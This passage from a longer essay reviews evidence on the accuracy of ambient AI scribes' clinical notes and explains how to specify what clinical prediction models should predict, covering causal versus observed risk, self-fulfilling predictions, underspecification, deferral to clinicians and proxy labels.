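Other studies report figures that look very different. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis, checked 356 drafts from their own visits. They found an omission in 18% of the drafts and invented content in 11.5%, and rated 5.3% as containing an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) is often cited for an invention rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Fox and colleagues explain that the invention rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcripts.

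A small rate per sentence can mean a large rate per note. If inventions occurred at random in 1.47% of sentences, the chance that a note of 30 sentences contained at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The standard for what counts as an error has an even larger effect. Fox and colleagues repeated the review on about a fifth of their notes with the same model and evidence, changing only the instructions from strict to lenient. The share of proposed errors that the model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes counted as containing an error rose from 28% to 97%.

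Two clinicians also checked samples of the findings. One upheld 20 of 21 and the other 12 of 12, which supports the count. But they also judged 13 of 13 rejected candidates to be real errors. Either the strict standard misses many real errors, or clinicians tend to accept any error suggested to them.

The census by Fox and colleagues also judges notes against the transcript. If the doctor saw that Mrs Doyle looked grey but nobody mentioned it, a note that leaves it out still counts as complete. Taylor's survey asked whether the draft left out anything the doctor would have included, so its 18% can cover things the doctor saw. The census found omissions in 15.4% of notes, which is close to 18%, but the two figures measure different things.

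Several of the omissions involve context that codes also lack. One draft in Taylor's study left out a discussion of safety at home and a recommendation of assisted living. In Ontario, a provincial agency gave recordings of two simulated visits to companies that wanted to sell scribes to doctors. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) reports that 17 of the 20 approved products missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine invented content.

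The companies had produced those notes offline, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. Accuracy made up 4% of the score that decided which products the agency approved, while a presence in Ontario made up 30%.

### Who notices what is missing

Vendors and hospitals rely on the doctor to catch errors before signing. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) argues that omissions are harder to catch than inventions, because the doctor can see a false sentence on the screen but has to remember a missing fact. Five of the Toronto doctors said they remembered less of a visit when a scribe took the notes. However, Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes.

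At Davis, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of notes untouched. Such light editing may have been reasonable, since the doctors who rated drafts found nothing wrong with 68% of them. But editing rates alone can't show whether a doctor read a draft and found it good or missed its errors by not reading it.

A second AI model could check the draft against the transcript. Fox and colleagues tested this with pairs of notes that differed by one error, measuring how often an AI judge gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact.

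The judges did better when they listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, along with 6.2% of the complete ones. The method also can't list a fact that nobody said aloud.

Regulators have not settled who is responsible for checking. The Ontario auditor found that the scribes did not require doctors to confirm that they had reviewed a note. The auditor praised the guidance in England, which tells hospitals to use only scribes registered as medical devices. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that 27 scribes are in use there and that none is regulated as a medical device. Either the guidance has had little effect, or registering a scribe involves much less than regulating it.

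### Comparisons with doctors' own notes

Doctors' notes have errors too, so a hospital needs to know whether an AI scribe's notes are worse. Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five staged primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The human notes scored higher for every visit, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports that the gap was as large as 23 points on a 50-point scale.

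The clinicians worked from the same recordings as the software, so their better performance did not come from seeing the patient. The recordings were often difficult. NEJM Clinician mentions conditions such as accented speakers in two visits, a noisy room in one, and masks on both people in one.

A smaller study, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, found the opposite. Across 18 pairs of notes, the scribe averaged 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians averaged 34.6. The scribe's notes were more thorough but slightly less accurate. Clinicians writing routine notes may take less care than volunteers in a study, which would help explain the different result. Both studies used versions of the same rating scale, which is not very reliable. Fox and colleagues cite a test on 220 emergency notes in which two ratings of each note had a correlation of only 0.07.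 Averaging several raters' scores helps, and a gap of 23 points is too large to dismiss, but small differences on this scale mean little.

The randomised trials have mostly tested whether scribes help doctors. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 physicians to one of two products or to usual care for two months. Time spent on notes fell by 9.5% relative to usual care with Nabla, but did not clearly change with Microsoft's DAX Copilot. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which probably diluted any effect. Burnout and workload scores improved with both products, and physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally".

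UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes another trial, in which 66 practitioners started using a scribe in three waves, and also reports less burnout. Consultant360, summarising what appears to be the same trial, adds that note quality stayed high, at 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5 on each measure. Saved time may not be the main reason burnout fell. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a larger study, without random assignment, in which the researchers considered the time savings too small to explain the drop in burnout. These results are good reasons for a hospital to offer its doctors scribes, but they don't show that patients fare better or that the record is a better source for prediction.

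### More of the visit, or more of what people said?

The optimistic view is that scribes capture far more of the visit than a tired doctor would type in the evening, and that they also change what doctors say. Ten of the 17 Toronto doctors thought patients understood more because the scribe prompted doctors to explain their reasoning aloud. If Mrs Doyle's emergency doctor had told her, "You look well, so I won't do the painful test," a scribe could have recorded why the result was missing. Two of the Toronto doctors also said they noticed patients' nonverbal cues more when they weren't typing, so a scribe may help doctors see things it can't record.

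Sceptics can reply that a model trained on these notes still has only what people said. Seven of the doctors described limits on what patients would disclose with a scribe present, and doctors may choose not to say sensitive things aloud while it is recording. Ten complained that casual remarks, such as small talk about relatives, ended up in the note. A scribe also depends on the doctor's questions, so even a perfect transcript won't show how Mrs Doyle will get to her next appointment if nobody asks her.

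Future prediction models will also learn from notes that software wrote. Billing coders who never met the patient rely on the signed note, so a diagnosis that a scribe invented or dropped could change the codes and the labels that developers derive from them. The errors also vary by product. In the census, one product accounted for all 53 missing diagnoses, and the other two accounted for all 42 examinations that were recorded but never took place.

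A model trained on notes from many hospitals could learn to recognise which product was used from such habits, much as the X-ray networks recognised each hospital's metal letters. If one product were more common in hospitals with sicker patients, its style would predict illness, and a hospital's risk scores would change as soon as it switched products. This is an inference from how models learn shortcuts, and none of the scribe studies tested it. Developers could test for it if hospitals stored the product's name, the original draft and the doctor's changes with every note. In the Davis pilot, the vendor could provide editing figures for only 960 of 7,545 notes.

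## Stating what a clinical model should predict

Even a hospital that stored every word of every visit would have to decide what its models should predict. "The patient's risk of dying" is an incomplete target because it doesn't specify what care the patient will get, which can change that risk several-fold.

### Observed risk and risk under a stated treatment

Let *X* stand for everything the model receives about a patient, *A* for the treatment the patient gets, and *Y* for the outcome, which is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. A model trained in the usual way estimates the observed risk, P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), which is the share of past patients with features *X* who died. Those patients did not all get the same treatment, so the observed risk is an average:

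P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) = Σₐ P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *A* = *a*) × P(*A* = *a* | *X*).

The sign Σₐ means "add up over every treatment *a*". The first factor is the death rate among patients who got treatment *a*, and the second is the share of patients who got it. The second factor reflects the staff's choices, so if they start choosing differently, the observed risk changes even though nobody's illness has.

A doctor choosing a treatment needs a different quantity, P(*Y*ᵃ = 1 | *X*), where *Y*ᵃ is the outcome a patient would have under treatment *a*, whether or not the patient gets it. This is what the death rate would be if every patient with features *X* got treatment *a*.

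Now suppose the staff chose treatments partly by a fact *U* that nobody recorded, such as how ill the patient looked. If *X* and *U* together account for their choices, the two death rates are

P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *A* = *a*) = Σᵤ P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *A* = *a*, *U* = *u*) × P(*U* = *u* | *X*, *A* = *a*)

P(*Y*ᵃ = 1 | *X*) = Σᵤ P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *A* = *a*, *U* = *u*) × P(*U* = *u* | *X*).

The two lines differ only in the last factor. The first uses the mix of ill-looking and well-looking people among those who got the treatment, and the second uses the mix among all patients. Converting one to the other requires data on *U*.

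In an invented example, an emergency department sees 1,000 patients with identical recorded features. Doctors admit the 400 who look unwell, and 40 of them die. They send the other 600 home, and 12 of those die. The observed risk of death is 52 in 1,000, or 5.2%. A hospital that wants to treat more of these patients at home needs to know the risk if all 1,000 went home, which depends on how many of the 400 would have died there.

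| Death rate of the 400 if sent home | Deaths among the 400 | Risk if all 1,000 went home |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, the same as the other 600 | 8 | 2.0% |
| 10%, the same as in hospital | 40 | 5.2% |
| 30% | 120 | 13.2% |

The same records fit every row, so without further assumptions the answer could be anything from 1.2% (if all 400 would have survived at home) to 41.2% (if all would have died).

The doctors admitted everyone who looked unwell, so no record shows how such a patient does at home. Adding a field for "looks unwell" would not be enough to fix this. According to *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020), estimating risk without a treatment requires records that include some untreated patients of every kind and contain the facts that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. These records do not meet the first condition. The data cannot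 confirm the second, so developers have to ask the people who made the decisions.

Tal (2023) points out in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that the mismatch remains even if every label is correct. The pneumonia project counted deaths correctly, but its doctors needed to compare patients as if all had received the same care.

### Four answers to one patient's question

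Van Geloven's team showed how much the choice matters with data from 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. The estimates below are for a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, which filters the blood through a machine.

| What might happen within ten years | Chance |
|---|---|
| Death, if nobody could have a transplant | 59–62% |
| Death, with transplants as available as in recent years | 43% |
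| Death before getting a transplant | 34% |
| Either death or a transplant | 95% |

All four are reasonable answers to "What is my risk?" The first is a range because the team estimated it in four ways. It is also the least certain, because it relies on the assumption that age, type of dialysis and, in two of the four versions, three later measurements account for who received a transplant. The other three figures don't rely on that assumption, but they hold only while hospitals allocate kidneys as they did then.

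It is often unclear exactly what a published model predicts. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict death in patients on dialysis. For five models, the developers stopped following patients at transplant and didn't explain how this changed the meaning of the risk. For three, they counted deaths after transplant, and for another three, they excluded patients who had received a transplant. The papers on the other five didn't say how transplants were handled.

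### What the objective has to settle

A developer can start by identifying the action that will follow a score, because that action determines much of the rest, including which label and which assumption about treatment are suitable.

The next decision is whose outcome to predict. The training data should cover the people staff will make decisions about, and a database of admitted patients does not cover everyone who comes to the emergency department. Tal gives the example of skin cancer, where labels usually come from biopsies. Doctors in the United States typically diagnose Black patients at a later stage, so early cancers among them may be scarce in the data even if every biopsy result is right.

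The choice of label causes the most trouble. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that training on a badly measured proxy can reproduce racial bias on a large scale, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. Mullainathan's slides, *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, pair the spending algorithm with the knee pain study under the lesson "Choice of label dictates outcome".

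An expert's opinion can also be a proxy. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) considers a program trained to predict what radiologists say about an X-ray. Its developers want the radiologists' considered judgement, but the labels also reflect tiredness. The paper cites evidence that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. Few developers could correct for this, because training data seldom include how long the radiologist had been working. The same problem occurs outside medicine, for example when a social media company trains a program to predict clicks in the hope of learning what people value. AI safety researchers call this a misspecified objective, meaning that the program does well at its stated task but the task differs from what its designers wanted.

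The objective must also define exactly when the prediction is made, since the sepsis studies showed how much accuracy can come from scores computed after doctors have acted. A developer should use the time at which each entry became visible to the software, which may be hours after the event it describes. The objective must list the inputs available at the moment of prediction and state what it means when each one is missing.

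Van Geloven and colleagues recommend choosing separately how to handle each treatment. Treatments that the score will not affect can be included as usual care, but the treatment that staff will use the score to decide on needs an explicit assumption. QRISK3, for example, is a British calculator of the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. Its developers started with people who were not taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, and ignored whether they began later. The calculated risk is therefore partly the risk of people on statins, so it is too low for a doctor who wants to know what will happen without them.

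Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in an *Invited Commentary*, call this problem treatment drop-in and support a practical remedy: adjusting the model using the drug's effect from clinical trials. A common shortcut is for a doctor to estimate what a drug would do by typing the blood pressure expected after treatment into the calculator. According to *Making predictions under interventions*, the result is not expected to be accurate. The calculator was built from people who happened to have that blood pressure, and they may differ in other ways from people whose pressure a drug has lowered.

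### A specification for a ward alert

Suppose a hospital wants to find ward patients who are deteriorating without anyone having noticed. A full objective might look like this.

| Decision | Specification |
|---|---|
| Action | A rapid response nurse sees the patient within 30 minutes. A low score never cancels a check or visit that staff have planned. |
| Patients | Adults on general wards, except those receiving only comfort care and those whom the rapid response team is already seeing |
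| Moment | Every hour from the second hour on the ward, using only entries visible to the software by then |
| Outcome | Death, cardiac arrest or new organ failure within 24 hours, in the judgement of two physicians who read the chart without seeing the score |
| Treatment | Usual ward care, with no visit prompted by the score |
| Inputs | Age, vital signs, laboratory results and the nurse's rating of concern from 0 to 10, but no orders for antibiotics, cultures or specialist advice |
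| Missing values | A missing laboratory result gets its own weight. If the last pulse, blood pressure or breathing rate is over eight hours old, the software asks for a new one and shows no score. |
| Threshold | The score that leads to about 12 visits a day, the most the team can manage |

Transfer to intensive care does not count as an outcome, because it depends on staff decisions and free beds. A patient's situation at the hour of the score determines whether they belong in the data, so a death still counts if the decision to give only comfort care came later. The rule for old vital signs prevents the model from treating a neglected patient as safe. The nurse's rating captures some tacit context directly, but it adds to the nurse's work, and the model would have to account for differences in how nurses rate patients.

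Before the alert exists, no patient gets a visit prompted by it, so every past patient received the treatment assumed in the treatment row. The observed risk is therefore the same as the risk under that treatment, and the hospital can train the model on its ordinary records if usual care doesn't change. After the launch, the patients with the highest scores get visits, so the two risks are no longer the same.

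The specification also has limits. Physicians reading a chart can recognise organ failure only if someone tested for it or described it. A high risk under usual care does not prove that a visit will help, since some of these patients will die whatever the nurse does.

### Predictions that come true because staff act on them

An accurate model can do harm if doctors use a poor forecast as a reason to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model uses the tumour's growth rate, because patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment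 from the patients who would respond best to it.

As an invented example, suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones, and used to give them all radiotherapy. The model correctly learns that 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast ones live for six months. The centre then stops treating anyone whose predicted chance is below 50%. Radiotherapy had not helped the patients with slow tumours, but without it only 20% of patients with fast tumours live for six months.

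| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 with slow tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors among 100 with fast tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Under the new policy, 20 patients lose their chance of living six months, yet the model's AUROC goes up because the group it had marked as likely to die now dies more often. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would conclude that the launch had gone well. If the hospital then retrained the model on the new records, the predicted chance of living six months would fall to 20% for patients with fast tumours, and the next doctor would have even more reason not to treat them.

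A useful model, by contrast, can score worse once staff act on its predictions. Suppose a model separates patients into two groups of 100, in which 30% and 10% would return to hospital within a month. A nurse phones everyone in the higher-risk group, and their rate drops to 10%. Because the calls worked, the model's AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.50, no better than guessing. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) draws the same contrast between a mortality model that leads staff to give up life-saving care and a readmission model whose warnings prevent readmissions.

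A change in AUROC is therefore uninformative unless one knows what staff did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what such a change means in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy that was the same for everyone.

| Whom staff treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
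| Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The phone calls fit the first row of the table, and the cancer centre fits the last. Few real hospitals fit any row exactly, because they previously treated some patients but not others. The researchers mention that a successful alert might lower the accuracy found in tests such as the first Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model. For that study's result, the later finding about scores computed after doctors had acted is a simpler explanation.

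They also prove a result about calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. If a model is well calibrated on past data and stays so after staff start using it, then either it has not changed anyone's treatment or it has changed treatment only where that makes no difference to the outcome. A model that improves care should therefore lose some calibration. In the cancer example, this loss would also have revealed the harm, because patients with fast tumours began to die more often than predicted. But deaths can also increase after a launch for other reasons, such as a bad winter or a change in which patients the centre accepts.

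The paper relies on a hypothetical case and on simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size. It shows that such harm can happen without unusual circumstances, but not how often. The researchers prefer to test a model with a trial like CONCERN's, which gives the model to randomly chosen groups of clinicians. They note that US and European medicines regulators' guidance on monitoring models after approval focuses on predictive performance, which would not catch the failure at the cancer centre.

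Another option is to train the model from the start to predict risk under a stated treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends this because such a forecast does not shift each time clinicians respond to it. This is sound when the records contain the reasons for treatment. In intensive care, those reasons often include how the patient looked and what the family wanted, which the structured record may not capture.

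### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Several models can satisfy even a well-chosen objective equally well. Suppose the staff of one hospital always order lactate and a blood culture together. A model could give the lactate order a weight of 1.2 and the culture order none, or the reverse, or 0.6 to each. All three versions give every patient the same score, so no test on that hospital's records can distinguish them. If the hospital starts ordering lactate for everyone, the first version multiplies the predicted odds by 3.3 for each patient who would not have had the test before, while the second version's predictions stay the same.

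In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on new data of the same kind. They trained models repeatedly, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights, and compared the models on "stress tests". Some tests measured accuracy within subgroups, some used data that differed from the training data in a chosen way, and some altered a single input to see whether the output changed when it should not. The models behaved differently from one another in every application the team tried, including medical images and predictions from health records.

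When a process is underspecified, a better model may exist that scores just as well on the usual test, and the developer only needs a way to pick it out. D'Amour and colleagues found that requiring the desired behaviour need not reduce accuracy on that test. In the pneumonia X-rays, by contrast, a developer who removed the shortcut would lose accuracy on the usual test.

Clinical experience is one source of requirements for a model's predictions. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) examines a prostate cancer model for risk curves that go up and down where clinicians expect a steady rise or fall. Forcing a curve to rise steadily may remove a quirk of training, but it may also hide a real effect of treatment, such as the fall in measured risk at very high creatinine. Developers should therefore find out why a curve changes direction before they constrain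 it.

The choice among models matters to individual patients as well. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared clinical models' predictions across many patient subgroups. A random forest and a logistic regression differed in 5.7% of subgroups. Among five models, at least one pair differed in 42.4%, though some of that increase may come from weaker models, since not all five met the study's standard for near-equal performance. The ranking of subgroups by model disagreement was also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.03 between two sets of patients, so a hospital could not use it to list the groups most at risk.

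### When the clinician knows more

A system does not have to make a prediction for every patient. In selective prediction, as *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) explains, it can decline to predict at a stated cost. Learning to defer goes further by taking account of how good the human alternative is. In a simple version, the system passes a case to a clinician when

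*m*(*X*) > *h*(*X*) + *c*,

where *m*(*X*) is the model's expected error on cases with features *X*, *h*(*X*) is the clinician's expected error on the same cases, and *c* is the cost of the clinician's time. Developers estimate both errors from past cases in which the model and a clinician each gave an answer and the truth later became known.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested the idea on chest X-rays that several human readers had each interpreted. The system could answer alone, pass the X-ray to a reader, or pass it on with the model's suggestion. It did better than the readers alone, the model alone, readers who always saw the suggestion, and a system without the third option. The readers worked from stored images, so the study does not test deferral to someone who has met the patient.

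Bedside knowledge is harder to use in this way, because the rule for deferring also depends on *X*. The rule can learn to send clinicians all breathless patients over 80 if they do better than the model on that group, but it cannot detect that a nurse has noticed something about one patient whose record looks ordinary. If clinicians do worse than the model on ordinary-looking cases in general, the system will never defer to them on that patient. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) adds that a system may also fail to defer when its own model is unreliable, and advises developers to check how often it defers. Staff therefore need to be able to step in even when the system has not deferred to them.

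When a doctor disagrees with a model, the doctor may have information the model lacks or may be wrong. Suppose a model rates a man with chest pain as high-risk and the doctor sends him home without testing his heart. He may have told her that he fell against a table that morning, or she may have been at the end of a long shift and judged him by his age. The record shows the same missing test in both cases.

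Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used patients' later health to tell these explanations apart. They built a model of heart attack risk and looked for emergency patients whose doctors' testing decisions did not match it. Doctors tested many predictably low-risk patients who did not benefit, though these tests should often have found something if the doctors had good private reasons for ordering them. Doctors also left some predictably high-risk patients untested, and heart attacks among such patients can show up later.

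So at least some of the disagreement was error. But the doctors had not seen the model's scores when they made these decisions, so they were not overriding it. A doctor who has seen a high score and still sends the patient home has probably thought about the reason, and may be right more often. The evidence from the care-management programme comes closer to real overrides, since doctors there could choose among patients whom an algorithm had scored. They corrected only a small part of the algorithm's racial bias.

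A hospital could study overrides by comparing them with outcomes. Suppose clinicians dismiss 100 alerts for patients whose average predicted risk was 30%. If about 30 of the patients deteriorate, the clinicians were no better than chance at choosing which alerts to dismiss. If only eight do, the clinicians probably knew something the model didn't, unless they watched these patients closely and prevented the other expected cases. Sending a second clinician to a random sample of the dismissed alerts would help distinguish these explanations. Having clinicians briefly note why they dismissed each alert would also help, and recurring reasons would show developers which facts to start recording.

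### Will more data and larger models close the gap?

Adding more patients will not settle a question that the records leave open. In the emergency department example, 1,000 patients give an observed risk of 5.2%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. A million similar patients would shrink the margin to about 0.04 points, but the risk if everyone went home could still be anything from 1.2% to 41.2%, because the extra records omit the same fact. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion about cancer models and adds that a more flexible algorithm will not help either. According to *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of models that follow patients over time, trustworthy use depends less on how powerful a model is than on whether its target, data and evaluation fit together.

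The objection is stronger if "more data" means new kinds of data. A field for the nurse's concern or a recording of the doctor's reasoning may capture part of *U*, and a language model can find reasons in notes that a simpler program would miss. Randomised trials also help because they assign treatment by chance. Unrecorded facts then cannot influence who gets the treatment, so researchers can compare the groups fairly without measuring *U*. Most trials are too small to give reliable answers for every kind of patient, so researchers combine them with ordinary records.

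Statisticians can also use substitutes for the missing fact, or events that change the treatment for reasons unrelated to the patient's health. For example, a bed shortage might lead doctors to send home some people they would usually admit. The 2024 paper by van Amsterdam's group describes such methods as narrowing the gap without closing it, because each relies on assumptions that may not hold exactly.

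Larger models help with underspecification. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that medical models with equal overall accuracy gave some patients conflicting predictions, and that these conflicts became less common when greater capacity made the models more accurate. Combining several models and declining to predict when they disagreed also helped. But models can agree and still all be wrong about what a doctor wants to know, as with the pneumonia patients who had asthma.

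### Is an imperfect proxy good enough for ranking?

A programme with 30 places can choose the 30 people with the greatest need without knowing each person's exact risk. A proxy can identify them even if its values are far too high or too low, as long as people with greater need always get higher values. Similarly, if a drug removes a quarter of everyone's risk, the people with the highest untreated risk gain the most from it, so a model that ranks patients by untreated risk also ranks them by benefit. *Making predictions under interventions* notes that prescribing rules are often based on this pattern, in which benefits grow with risk while harms stay fixed or grow more slowly.

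Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, defend ordinary prediction models on broader grounds. They were answering an article that suggested any model that doesn't account for cause and effect may be useless or harmful. They call this overstated, because a prediction model is meant to estimate the chance of an outcome, not what would happen if someone changed a risk factor. That is a fair defence of models used to plan staffing or tell patients what usually happens, but it is less reassuring when a score decides who gets a treatment that affects the outcome.

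A proxy can also rank patients correctly and still fail at a fixed threshold. British doctors use QRISK to decide whether to offer a statin, with a threshold of 10% for ten-year risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one patient's risk without statins is 12% and another's is 9%. In the training data, 80% of people like the first patient started statins soon afterwards, which cut their risk by a quarter, but only 10% of people like the second did. The model learns risks of 9.6% and 8.8%. The order is right, but the first patient falls below the threshold. If the first patient's risk were 11% and everyone like him had started statins, the model would learn 8.3% and the order would be wrong too.

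Ranking patients by a proxy fails when the gap between the proxy and the target varies between patients, as it did when people with poor access to care spent less for the same illness. A high overall correlation can hide this, because the errors may fall mostly on one group or cluster near the cut-off, where they change who gets a place. A developer can check by measuring the target more directly in a sample of patients on both sides of the cut-off. For a care programme, this might mean examining a few hundred people and asking them about their health.

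When the label is a proxy, *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* recommends excluding a feature if, among patients who are alike in the other features, it is associated with a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse. In a model that predicts spending, living close to a clinic might be such a feature if it leads to more appointments and better health. To apply this rule, a developer has to know which way the feature is related to the true outcome, which requires either measurements of that outcome for some patients or good evidence from elsewhere.
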